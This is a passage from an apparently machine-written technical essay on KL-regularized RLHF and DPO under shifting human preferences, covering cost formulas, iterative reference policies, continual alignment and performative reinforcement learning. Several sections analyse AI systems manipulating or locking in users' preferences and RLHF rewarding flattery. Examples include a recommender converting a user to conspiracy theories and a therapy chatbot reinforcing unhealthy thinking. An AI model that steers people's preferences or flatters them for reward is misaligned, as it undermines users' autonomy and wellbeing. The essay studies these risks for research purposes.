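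For longer tasks, *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) uses a version of the formula that sums the divergences at each step the deployed policy takes, discounting later steps. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a similar result for language models, token by token. The divergence at each step or token can help show where the policy is outdated. If people have only lost patience with long answers, for example, most of the divergence should come at the points where an answer could have stopped.

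### Estimating the cost from the change in reward

Nobody can compute π*_T for a real language model, but the cost of an old optimum depends only on how the reward has changed. Suppose π is optimal for an old reward r_0, and write D(y) = r_T(y) − r_0(y) for the change. The new optimum is then π(y) exp(D(y)/β), rescaled to add up to one. Substituting this into the KL divergence gives

(8) cost = β log E_π[ exp(D/β) ] − E_π[D],

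where E_π is the average over responses from the deployed policy. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves this identity for a policy that is optimal for an estimated reward and judged by the true one. The algebra is the same for an old reward and a new one.

A developer with an old and a new reward model can estimate (8) by sampling responses from the deployed policy and scoring each with both models. If the policy was trained with DPO, the developer can use its implicit reward in place of r_0, because every policy is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward.

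The sample may not contain the responses people now want. The early optimum produces B only 1.8% of the time, so 50 samples have a 40% chance of containing no B. D is then the same for every response in the sample, so the estimated cost is zero.

To get a simpler formula, subtract the average of D to leave X = D − E_π[D], which turns (8) into β log E_π[exp(X/β)]. When X is small compared with β, exp(X/β) is close to 1 + X/β + X²/(2β²). The middle term averages to zero, so

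cost ≈ Var_π(D) / (2β).

The shortfall from a small change in reward therefore grows with the square of the change. A change that adds the same amount to every response's reward still causes no shortfall, because it has no variance.

For changes of any size there is an upper bound. Let R be the range of D, the largest change in reward for any response minus the smallest. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, says that log E[exp(X/β)] is at most R²/(8β²), so

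cost ≤ R² / (8β).

With two responses, R is the size of the change in the reward gap. Here is how the approximation and the bound do at β = 1:

| Old gap → new gap | Exact cost | Var/(2β) | R²/(8β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 0.5 | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| 0 → −1 (the reference policy) | 0.120 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 4 → 6 | 0.020 | 0.035 | 0.500 |
| 4 → 2 | 0.073 | 0.035 | 0.500 |
| 4 → −1 (the early optimum) | 1.205 | 0.221 | 3.125 |

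The reference policy is in the table because it is optimal for a reward that treats all responses alike.

The approximation works well for the first two changes but gives less than a fifth of the true cost for the last. The deployed policy hardly ever produces B, so the variance of D under that policy is only 0.44, although the gap has moved by 5. In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) prove that the cost is at most the average squared difference between the two rewards, divided by β, where the average is over a policy that is optimal for some reward between the old and the new. This bound helps explain the failure, because as the gap passes through zero on its way from +4 to −1, the optimal policy produces A and B equally often and the variance of D reaches 6.25.

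The approximation also gives the same loss whether a gap of 4 grows to 6 or shrinks to 2, but the true loss is more than three times as large when it shrinks. The approximation is therefore most likely to understate the loss when people turn against something the model does nearly all the time, which is also when the developer most needs a warning.

For large changes, Liu replaces the 1/2 in the approximation with (e^b − 1 − b)/b², where b = R/β, which gives a guaranteed upper bound. For the early optimum, this bound is 2.5, which is tighter than 3.125 but still twice the true value.

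These formulas apply to both drift and estimation error, since both make the reward behind the policy differ from the right one. Estimation error typically shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of labels. When the error is small, the resulting loss in objective value is proportional to its square, so doubling the labels halves that loss. Zhao and colleagues use this to show that KL-regularized training needs far fewer labels than earlier analyses had implied. But collecting more labels from the old period doesn't change D, so it doesn't reduce the loss from drift.

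The loss from using an outdated policy grows roughly with the square of the change in the gap, which also matters for deciding how often to retrain. Suppose a gap that starts at zero moves steadily by 0.1 a month, with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy. The loss is approximately 0.045 after six months and 0.18 after twelve. Retraining on current labels every six months instead of every twelve doubles the number of runs and cuts the average loss to a quarter, from 0.06 to 0.015. If preferences move randomly instead, the expected squared change grows in proportion to time, and retraining twice as often only halves the average loss.

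### Why a small β helps and hurts

Both formulas divide by β, and a small β also lets a policy fit its reward closely. Brantley and colleagues trained with a β of only 0.001 to get that close fit. This is a safe choice for math problems because their correct answers don't change.

Suppose people are nearly indifferent between two responses, A and B. They prefer A by 0.1 when they give the labels and B by 0.1 later. The reference policy is uniform.

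| β | Probability of A | Reward gained over the reference, before the change | Reward lost against the reference, after the change | Cost after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.046 |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 |

At β = 1, training adds almost no reward and almost no risk from a later change in preferences. At β = 0.01, the policy concentrates its probability on the response the labels favor, so it gets all the available reward while the labels are current but produces the less popular response practically every time after preferences change.

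By (8), the cost can never exceed R, however small β gets, and in the table it levels off at 0.1, the full size of the new gap. In the running example, the early optimum's cost is slightly lower at β = 0.1 than at β = 1 (1.00 against 1.21), because the KL penalty contributes little at the smaller β. Current users are still worse off, since the expected reward they lose relative to the optimum for the same β rises from 0.71 to 1.00.

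A developer who expects preferences to drift therefore has a reason to choose a larger β than would be best for a fixed reward. The larger β only limits the harm if preferences do drift, and it makes the policy fit today's preferences less well.

### Retraining from the original reference policy or the latest one

Suppose the developer has now collected enough labels from current users to fit their reward, and has to choose the reference policy for the new run. With the original reference policy, the result is

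π ∝ π_ref exp(r_T/β),

which doesn't involve the old reward, so one run reaches the current users' optimum whatever the previous model did.

The alternative is to use the latest policy as the next reference. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes this as the typical arrangement in *iterative DPO*, which repeats DPO over several rounds of labels. The first round gives π_1 ∝ π_ref exp(r_1/β). The second multiplies π_1 by exp(r_2/β), and so on, so after n rounds

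π_n ∝ π_ref exp( (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n)/β ).

The rewards add up. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), which trains models that take images as input, calls this the "cumulative-reward" property and counts it as an advantage. It is an advantage if each round teaches something that remains true. In the running example, however, the early gap of +4 stays in the sum, and each round of current labels subtracts only 1:

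| Rounds on current labels | Probability of A, original reference | Probability of A, latest reference | Cost, latest reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% | 98.2% | 1.21 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 95.3% | 1.07 |
| 2 | 26.9% | 88.1% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 0.46 |
| 4 | 26.9% | 50.0% | 0.12 |
| 5 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 0 |
| 6 | 26.9% | 11.9% | 0.07 |

B doesn't lead until the fifth round, even with perfect labels from current users in every round. The fifth round happens to reach those users' optimum because 4 − 5 = −1, and the sixth overshoots it.

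The usual checks would not reveal this delay. After the first round, the implicit reward relative to the latest reference ranks B above A by exactly 1, so the DPO loss is at its minimum and the policy would score perfectly on reward accuracy, even though it still produces A 95% of the time. The developer can detect the problem only by looking at the model's outputs or computing the implicit reward relative to the original reference.

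The delay also grows with the number of rounds already run on early labels. If the developer had run three such rounds instead of one, the accumulated gap would be +12, and B would take the lead only in the thirteenth round on current labels. Unlike discounting, which reduces the influence of old labels, a chain of references keeps every past round at full weight, even if the developer has deleted the labels.

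When preferences stay the same, each round adds the same reward to the sum, so ten rounds give the policy that a single round would give at β/10. Each round's penalty limits only the distance from the previous model, so the total distance from the original can grow without limit.

In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study such loops when the latest model also writes some of the responses that people compare. They prove that if updates are aggressive and most responses come from the latest model, the policy can collapse onto extreme solutions with little variety when preferences are strongly consistent, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Under the same conditions, the policy can oscillate forever when preferences are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Most of their analysis concerns IPO, a variant of DPO, but they find similar behaviour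 in DPO and identify settings that guarantee convergence.

Drift makes the circular case more plausible. If people ranked the responses A, B, C in one period, B, C, A in the next and C, A, B in a third, labels pooled equally from the three periods would form this kind of circle, even though nobody ever held circular preferences.

### What speaks for each choice

Retraining with the original reference makes the result independent of earlier policies, so an error in last year's reward model disappears with last year's policy. *TPMM-DPO* warns that with a moving reference, a policy distorted by noisy preferences passes its bias on to the next objective. Errors that vary independently from round to round partly cancel when added together, but a bias shared by every round, such as labellers favouring longer responses, grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

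A fixed reference also limits how far the model can move in total. Brantley and colleagues attribute their method's small divergence from the original reference to using that reference throughout. For their seven-billion-parameter model, the divergence was 0.078, compared with 0.124 to 0.172 for the three other methods they tested. But the reward never changed in these runs, so they provide evidence that the method stays close to the reference without testing how well it adapts to reward drift.

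The main argument for using the latest policy as the reference is that the model retains learned preferences that the new labels don't cover. Suppose the developer collects new labels only where preferences seem to have changed, and people still prefer A by 4 on a prompt without new labels. With the latest policy as the reference, an unrestricted model keeps giving A 98.2% of the time on that prompt. With the original reference, it goes back to 50%, a loss of 1.33. Using the latest policy leads to a smaller loss, 1.07, on the prompt where preferences reversed. If preferences have changed on only a small share of prompts and the new labels cover nothing else, using the latest policy will do better on average.

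A moving reference can also reach responses that the original model almost never gives. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* argues that a fixed reference can fail for such responses. Once training lifts a preferred response above its tiny reference probability, the implicit reward gap becomes large and the DPO gradient fades, though the response may still be rare. The penalty is supposed to limit change in this way, but that is unhelpful if the original model was bad at something people now want. If a response starts at one in a million and has a reward advantage of 3β, one round can't bring it to even odds, but five rounds with a moving reference can.

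A developer can compromise by splitting the penalty between the original and latest policies. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* derives the exact optimum for a penalty split among several reference policies. It has the usual form, with the single reference replaced by a weighted geometric mean of the references. If the original and latest policies get equal weight, each round halves the accumulated gap before adding the new one. In the running example, the gap goes from +4 to +1, then −0.5, then −1.25, so B leads after two rounds instead of five. The gap eventually settles at −2, twice the current users' gap of −1, because half of each round's result carries over to the next. Doubling β would make it settle at −1, but B would then take three rounds to lead.

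The reference policy and the starting weights are also separate choices. A developer can start training from the deployed model to save compute and still use the original model's probabilities as the reference in the DPO loss. If the policy is flexible enough and training converges, the result depends on the reference and not on the starting weights. A short run may leave traces of the old policy, so it's worth comparing its outputs with those of a run started from the original model.

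*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tests whether planted traits, such as misanthropy, grow from cycle to cycle when a four-billion-parameter model is repeatedly trained with DPO. In the runs that restarted from the initial model every cycle, the two traits it reports on did not grow. Each cycle used its starting model as the reference, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reference from that of the starting weights. It also tested planted traits, not changes in what people prefer.

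### Continual preference learning

Continual alignment methods are meant to teach a model new preferences while preserving what it has already learned. *COPR* (2024) gives the example of a social media chatbot that should keep up with current opinion without forgetting historical facts.

COPR defines the target for each new task using the previous policy as the reference, so its targets accumulate rewards as described above. It trains the model towards the new target while limiting how far the model moves from the targets for earlier tasks. To check those limits, it keeps a sample of old data (5% in the main experiments). A multiplier raises the weight on an old task when the model starts to forget it.

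The test was a sequence of three tasks for Llama-7B: answering questions helpfully and harmlessly, summarizing Reddit posts, and continuing film reviews in a positive tone. Automatic preference models scored the results from 0 to 1 after the last task.

| Method | Questions | Summaries | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining with RLHF on all old and new data | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.692 |
| COPR | 0.860 | 0.783 | 0.679 |
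| DPO with 5% of old data replayed | 0.828 | 0.775 | 0.672 |

COPR performed nearly as well as full retraining without needing all the old data. Its limits on forgetting contributed substantially to this result, since removing them lowered its average score from 0.774 to 0.700.

These results are encouraging for a developer who wants to add new kinds of prompts. They aren't evidence about drift, because no one in the test changed their mind about a response and the three tasks never conflict. A sufficiently flexible policy could be optimal for all three at once.

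Retaining old targets is a problem if preferences on the same prompt reverse. COPR's starting objective minimizes the sum of the policy's KL divergences from all the targets so far. In the running example, the first target has a gap of +4, and the second, which uses the first policy as its reference, has a gap of +3. The policy that minimizes the sum has a gap of 3.5 and gives A 97.1% of the time. The full method replaces this sum with adjustable limits and uses a different reward scale, so its exact result would differ, but the limits would still pull the model towards A.

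Full retraining, which COPR treats as the upper bound on performance, has a related weakness because it combines old and new data. If there are equal numbers of early and current labels, the retrained policy gives A 62.5% of the time, at a cost of 0.28. Going back to the original reference policy removes the old reward from the starting point, but the developer must also remove the outdated labels from the data.

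That suggests sorting the old labels before retraining. The developer can show current users a sample of old pairs from each kind of prompt, keep the old labels where users still agree with them, and replace them where they don't. Training from the original reference policy on the updated labels would give the current optimum on prompts where people changed their minds and preserve the rest. Relabelling takes people's time, and a small sample can miss a modest change in preferences, which at a small β can still make the policy much worse by current preferences.

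## Choosing which date's preferences to optimize

Anyone who relabels old data for current users assumes that current users' preferences are the right target. Son and colleagues assumed the same when they measured regret against r_T. But the formula for the optimal policy works for any reward, so someone has to choose which one to use.

### Rewards that change during use

Carroll and colleagues study this choice by extending the *Markov decision process*, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeatedly takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The standard model uses one reward function for every step. Their *dynamic-reward* version adds the person's *cognitive state*, which includes their preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects their judgement. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change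 the person's cognitive state.

If a single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, there is no need to choose between dates. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the problem *normatively ambiguous*. In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing, which has a reward of 0. Bob initially assigns a reward of −100 to being shown a conspiracy theory, but seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who assigns +100 to the next one. If the system stops showing them to him, he goes back to his old views.

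The *real-time reward* objective scores each step by the person's reward at that step. Showing Bob conspiracy theories at every one of H steps gives a total reward of −100 + 100(H − 1), which is positive for any H above 2, so the optimal policy converts him even though he objects at the start. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks have roughly this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

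Preference labels can't show that these numbers are right and Bob really is better off, because adding up rewards from different cognitive states requires a common scale, and the labels don't determine one. Suppose we subtract 200 from every reward that the converted Bob gives. His choices between actions stay the same, and so do his labels, but each later conspiracy theory now has a reward of −100 and the best policy is to leave him alone.

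### How a learned reward can lock in early preferences

The *initial reward* objective scores every step by the person's reward at the start. It protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his reward, the optimal policy keeps showing them to him. If he returns to his old views, the policy converts him again, regardless of what he now thinks. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Refitting the reward model periodically may not help, because a person the system keeps in one state will continue to give labels that favour that state.

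Learning a reward and then optimizing it can be interpreted as using the initial-reward objective. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose developer fits a reward model to a user, Charlie, while he still endorses unhealthy thought patterns. Training on long simulated conversations then teaches the chatbot to encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

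In the running example, a policy trained on the early labels is outdated, but lock-in would also require that seeing A 98.2% of the time keeps users from changing their minds.

The initial-reward objective can also push people away from their starting preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants to be a poet but would hate being one. Maximizing his initial reward means steering him into poetry and keeping him there, even though he would rate every step at −10 once he is a poet.

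### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives on several such examples. The table gives the optimal behaviour for Bob, starting from his original views, and for Derek.

| Objective | Reward that scores each step | Converts Bob? | Steers Derek into poetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at that step | Yes | No |
| Final | The person's at the end | Yes | Yes, until the last step |
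| Initial | The person's at the start | No | Yes |
| Natural shifts | What the person's would have been without the AI | No | Yes |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at that step, with no influence allowed | No | No |
| Myopic | The person's now, looking one step ahead | No | Yes |
| Privileged | One that the developer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | No | No |

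ParetoUD allows a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reachable reward function. Among those policies, it picks one for which no alternative scores higher under one reward function without scoring lower under another. In both examples, ParetoUD and the constrained objective avoid harm by doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be of much use.

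Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, but it also leaves out delayed harms. A recommender that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait because the loss of trust comes later.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real settings, and that AI systems can't avoid influencing people. They propose limiting that influence instead. One of their constraints, *reflective endorsement*, caps how dissatisfied people may be with the whole course of events when they look back at the end. Used alone, it would let the system convert Bob, since the converted Bob approves. The proposal therefore relies on its other constraints, such as limits on how far a system may shift someone's beliefs and preferences. Kanwal and Tran sketch the mathematics,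 but someone would still have to measure these shifts and set the limits.

### Where RLHF fits

Which of these objectives RLHF resembles depends on what counts as a step and on when people give feedback. Carroll and colleagues match the main variants as follows:

- With each word piece as a step, standard RLHF resembles the final-reward objective, because labellers judge a response after reading all of it. This can reward flattery or false authority that wins the labeller over along the way.
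- With each conversation turn as a step, the same training resembles the myopic objective, since it optimizes only the next response.
- Training on the total of users' ratings after every turn resembles the real-time objective.
- Learning a reward first and then optimizing it over long conversations resembles the initial-reward objective.

These matches depend on idealized assumptions, for example that the recorded text reveals the cognitive state of the person who gave the feedback. If these assumptions fail, labels from different people and dates blend into, in effect, a privileged reward that nobody chose and that may not match any state a person could be in. The gap of 0.51 that training fits to the evenly pooled labels is a small example.

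### The case for each date

The case for optimizing *initial preferences* is strongest when people make a commitment. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to order fast food. If the assistant follows her latest request, her earlier one has no effect.

*Current preferences* are those of the people the answers will affect. This seems a decisive reason to use them for matters of style, since the early labellers' taste for long answers is no reason to give long answers to users who want short ones. Alice's case is harder because she made both requests, and respecting her autonomy could mean honouring either.

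*Later preferences* have the benefit of hindsight. Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal by the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own later judgement. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge could pass this test by changing that judgement, and suggests that people should approve of a nudge both before and after it. ParetoUD extends his condition to every state the person could reach. Pettigrew has also proposed weighting a person's past, present and future selves. In the running example, equal weights on the two dates would give A 81.8% of the time, though most current users prefer B.

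*Reflective preferences* are the preferences people would have if they were well informed and calm and had time to think. They are appealing because they don't depend on a date, but nobody fully meets these conditions, so nobody can supply the labels. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any method could reliably recover such preferences from the inconsistent feedback people give. A developer can get somewhat closer by giving labellers the relevant facts and more time.

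### Learning, fatigue and manipulation

Keswani and colleagues ask whether AI should follow people's earlier preferences, their later ones or neither. They answer that it depends on whether people have adopted new values or are merely tired or distracted, so a later label isn't necessarily better than an earlier one.

The change from +4 to −1 in the running example could have several causes, and the labels could be identical under each. Users may have learned that the long answers contain more errors, which would make the new labels better evidence of what both groups wanted. Labellers may have grown tired and picked whichever answer was quicker to read, which would make the old labels better evidence. Or a company may have spent a year persuading people to like short answers because they cost less to produce.

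Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their formal model. They keep the mathematics of Bob's example but change the story to one about an AI personal trainer. A tired person doesn't want to be nudged into exercising but is glad of it once energized. Many readers who object to converting Bob will approve of the trainer. Because the reward numbers are the same in both stories, a developer can't use them to decide which preference changes are legitimate and needs evidence about what caused the changes.

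Changes in belief are sometimes easier to handle. Carroll and colleagues think it strange to say that someone's reward changed when the person only learned a fact, and suggest one could score actions by how people would judge them if their beliefs were correct. For old labels, this could mean telling new labellers which answer was wrong before they compare the pair.

### Evidence that assistants change preferences

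Manipulation is a concern for training only if the model can change what people want. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to an AI changes people's preferences. In two experiments, people chose whether to discuss an emotional experience with a person or a chatbot, then were randomly assigned to one or the other for five minutes. Only those who had chosen the chatbot rated its support above a person's. But talking to the chatbot made people more willing to choose it next time, whatever their first choice had been. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people had short daily conversations with an AI. Their preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

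*Tailored to you* (2026) reports that repeated sessions of relationship advice from a model changed how people saw the model and how they felt about seeking advice. Many of the changes appeared with and without personalization, which suggests that exposure matters, although taking part in a long study could also have contributed. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) is named for its main result, which comes from a study with 12 sessions over three weeks.

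These findings mostly concern how people feel about assistants and other people. Someone could grow fonder of chatbots without changing which of two answers they prefer. So the evidence makes it plausible that a model affects the labels developers later train on, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

### A reward that depends on the policy

We can still work out what such an effect would do. Suppose people like a response more the more often the model gives it:

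r_π(y) = r(y) + cπ(y).

The strength of the effect is set by c, and a negative c means that people tire of what they see often. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) defines two solutions for problems of this kind. A *performatively optimal* policy has the highest score after people have adapted to it. A *performatively stable* policy is optimal for the reward it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

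With this reward, the KL-regularized objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) + c Σ π(y)² − β KL(π‖π_ref).

At a maximum, the derivative with respect to π(y) must be the same for every response, because otherwise moving probability from one response to another would raise the score. The derivative of cπ(y)² is 2cπ(y), which gives

(9) π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( (r(y) + 2cπ(y)) / β ).

A developer who retrains repeatedly does something different. Each round collects labels from people who have adapted to the deployed policy, and then treats their reward as fixed. If the process settles, it does so where

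(10) π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( (r(y) + cπ(y)) / β ).

Making a response slightly more common affects the expected reward in two ways. The response earns its current reward, r(y) + cπ(y), more often. People also come to like it more, which raises its reward in the cases where they already received it and adds another cπ(y). Retraining accounts only for the first effect.

Take the current users' rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B, with β = 1, a uniform reference policy and c = 1. Writing p for the probability of A, equation (10) becomes log(p/(1−p)) = −1 + (2p − 1), and equation (9) has 2(2p − 1) in place of (2p − 1). Solving them numerically gives:

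| Policy | Probability of A | Reward gap once people adapt | Score once people adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum if c were 0 | 26.9% | −1.46 | 1.23 |
| Repeated retraining | 15.6% | −1.69 | 1.32 |
| Performatively optimal | 5.9% | −1.88 | 1.36 |

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) treats the performatively optimal policy as the desired one and the stable policy as second best. That ranking is debatable when the changing reward is a person's preference. For people with a gap of −1.88, the ordinary optimum would give A 13.2% of the time. The performatively optimal policy gives A only 5.9% of the time because showing people more of B makes them like B more. The same incentive leads the real-time objective to convert Bob.

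### Why several solutions can exist

If c is large enough compared with β, whichever response is common can become popular enough to stay common. With c = 4, equation (10) has three solutions, at 0.7%, 79.3% and 90.1% for A. Retraining from the reference policy ends at 0.7%, while retraining from the early labellers' optimum ends at 90.1%, where the score is 3.01 instead of 4.29. The middle solution is unstable, so retraining moves away from it.

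At 90.1%, users sincerely prefer A by a gap of 2.2, and fresh labels in every round would confirm it, so lock-in can occur even when none of the data is outdated.

With two responses and a uniform reference policy, equation (10) can have several solutions only if c exceeds 2β, and equation (9) only if c exceeds β. For the current users' gap of −1 and β = 1, equation (10) has several solutions only if c exceeds about 3.9. *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I* (Brock and Durlauf, 2001) shows the same pattern in choices that people make under social pressure, where several equilibria can arise once the social influence passes a threshold. It also compares these equilibria with what a planner would choose for everyone.

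Retraining may also never settle. If c = −4, so that people quickly tire of whatever they see most, it ends up alternating between giving A 95% of the time and giving it 1% of the time. Mandal and colleagues prove that, with a quadratic penalty instead of KL divergence, repeated retraining converges if the penalty is strong enough compared with how sharply the environment reacts to the policy. In the two-response case above, a β greater than half the absolute value of c is enough.

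*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) notes that repeatedly refitting a reward model to the newest policy's responses isn't guaranteed to converge either, even when preferences are fixed, because a small change in the reward model can produce a very different policy.

### What DPO on logged labels leaves out

DPO trained on stored labels captures neither the extra term in equation (9) nor the process that leads to equation (10). The labels reflect the reward r(y) + cπ₀(y), where π₀ is the policy people were used to when they labeled the data. That reward stays the same however far the new policy moves, so DPO carries out a single round of retraining. RLHF with a frozen reward model has the same limitation.

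Suppose c = 1 and users labelled the responses while the early labellers' optimum was in use. Seeing A 98.2% of the time raises their gap from −1 to −0.04, so DPO gives A 49.1% of the time. Deploying this new policy makes it outdated, because users adapt to it and their gap falls to −1.02, for which the optimum would give A 26.5% of the time.

The developer could collect new labels after each deployment to measure how the gap changes, and then look for a stable policy. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) presents a general method for finding approximately stable models with exponentially fewer deployments than an earlier algorithm. Finding the performatively optimal policy is harder. Chen and Huang's algorithm tries out nearby policies to estimate how small changes in the policy affect the score. For a chatbot, this would mean giving different groups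 of users slightly different models for long enough to change their preferences.

Even then, comparisons alone wouldn't be enough. If using a policy raises or lowers people's reward for every response by the same amount, the scores change but the labels and the stable policies don't. In the example with c = 1, subtracting Σ π(y)² from every reward leaves the labels unchanged but moves the performative optimum from 5.9% back to 26.9%. To tell these cases apart, the developer would have to measure how satisfied people are with the answers they get, as well as which answers they prefer.
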